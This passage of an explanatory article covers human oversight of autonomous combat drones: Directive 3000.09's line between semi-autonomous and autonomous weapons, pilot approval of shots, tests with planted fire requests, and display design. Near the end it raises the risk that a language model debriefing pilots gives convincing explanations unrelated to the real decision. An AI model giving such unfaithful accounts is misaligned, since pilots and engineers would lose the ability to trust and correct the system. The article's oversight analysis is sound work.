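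The exercise also involves pilots who do not command the CCAs. Cantwell reports that officials think every flight in a large formation must trust the CCAs to stay in their assigned airspace and keep their distance. Most of those pilots will have had little practice with CCAs. No results had appeared by early December, and a safe flight among many other aircraft would be weak evidence of how well the pilots judged the CCAs' decisions.

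### Authority to fire

Officials often describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than its text, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They were still citing the directive in 2026, but it is unclear from published accounts whether they meant the January 2023 version or a later one.

The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

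If a pilot selects track 12 and a CCA then follows it, chooses the moment to fire and guides the missile, the CCA is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot says "keep enemy fighters away from the tanker" and the CCA decides which aircraft to shoot, it is acting as an autonomous one. The same aircraft could therefore change category when its orders or software change.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The exceptions include supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles or that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at itself might qualify for an exception, but one sent to hunt enemy fighters probably would not.

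Current practice is stricter than the text, and even the Eglin agents trained by deep reinforcement learning need permission before a simulated shot. The Aerospace America article on adjustable autonomy makes the common distinction between a person "in the loop", who must approve an action such as a missile launch before it happens, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. The second arrangement may be enough for surveillance. The War on the Rocks article predicts that agents may one day control the whole flight from engine start to return, except for selecting targets and using weapons.

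Requiring a pilot's approval adds safety only if the pilot sometimes refuses. The trusting pilot in the invented example would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot, but would stop only two of the 20 wrong ones. Instructors could test whether pilots refuse wrong shots by planting requests to fire at friendly aircraft in simulator sessions. If a pilot refused all of 20 independent planted requests, the 95 percent confidence limit on their long-run approval rate for such requests would still be as high as 14 percent, so the test would need repeating throughout training. The software should also treat silence as a refusal, because a busy pilot may not answer.

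### What helps a pilot refuse

With the costs used in the table, a pilot should approve a shot only if the expected cost of a mistake is smaller than the expected cost of a missed chance. If p is the probability that the target is hostile, this means

10 · (1 − p) < 1 · p, so p > 10/11, or about 91 percent

A display could show p directly, but the number has to be accurate. In the earlier example of an overconfident classifier, fusion put a contact at 92 percent hostile when the true figure was 31 percent. A pilot who followed the rule would have approved that shot. It would also help to show the conflict behind the number, which in this case was that the radio emissions suggested an enemy and the camera suggested a friend. Roza describes software from Collins Aerospace that would calculate a pilot's odds of completing a mission, and the same caution applies to it. A pilot can read one number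 quickly but cannot tell from it which assumption is doubtful.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested how much an automated assistant should explain. Participants used the assistant to direct several uncrewed vehicles. It recommended two plans for each mission, and its first choice was wrong three times in eight. At the lowest level of explanation it showed only the plans, and at higher levels it added its reasons, then its uncertainty. With more information, participants better judged when to accept the first choice, and their workload and response times did not increase. This is encouraging for CCA displays, although the participants were sitting at a computer, not flying a fighter.

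Explanations can also make people too willing to agree. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that people doing several text-based tasks were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when it explained them, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. This may depend on whether the explanation tells the user what the system does not know, which gives a reason to refuse, or only argues for its answer, which mostly gives a reason to accept. For a firing request, a useful display would show which sensors support the identification, whether they are independent, how old the track is, and whether the contact resembles anything in the training data. The pilot would have about 10 seconds to read it, so the display should put any conflicting evidence first.

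Longer explanations can wait until after landing. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wants to ask a large language model what the autonomy did at a particular time and why. Cantwell reports that Jensen wants the answers in "pilot language", because engineers' usual analysis would not suit a front-line squadron. Such debriefs could help pilots learn which surprises to accept and which to override.

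However, a language model could produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Javorsek rates end-to-end reinforcement learning policies as having "very little explainability" but high potential for new tactics, and hybrid designs as having some of both. With a design like PHANG-MAN's, the debrief could at least show which specialist policy was controlling the aircraft at each moment.

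Engineers can check other explanations by rerunning the policy on the recorded flight with one input changed. If the explanation given in the debrief is that the CCA turned away because it detected an enemy radar, they can remove that detection and see whether the CCA still turns. If it does, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete, and a pilot who believed it would expect the wrong behavior from the CCA on the next flight.
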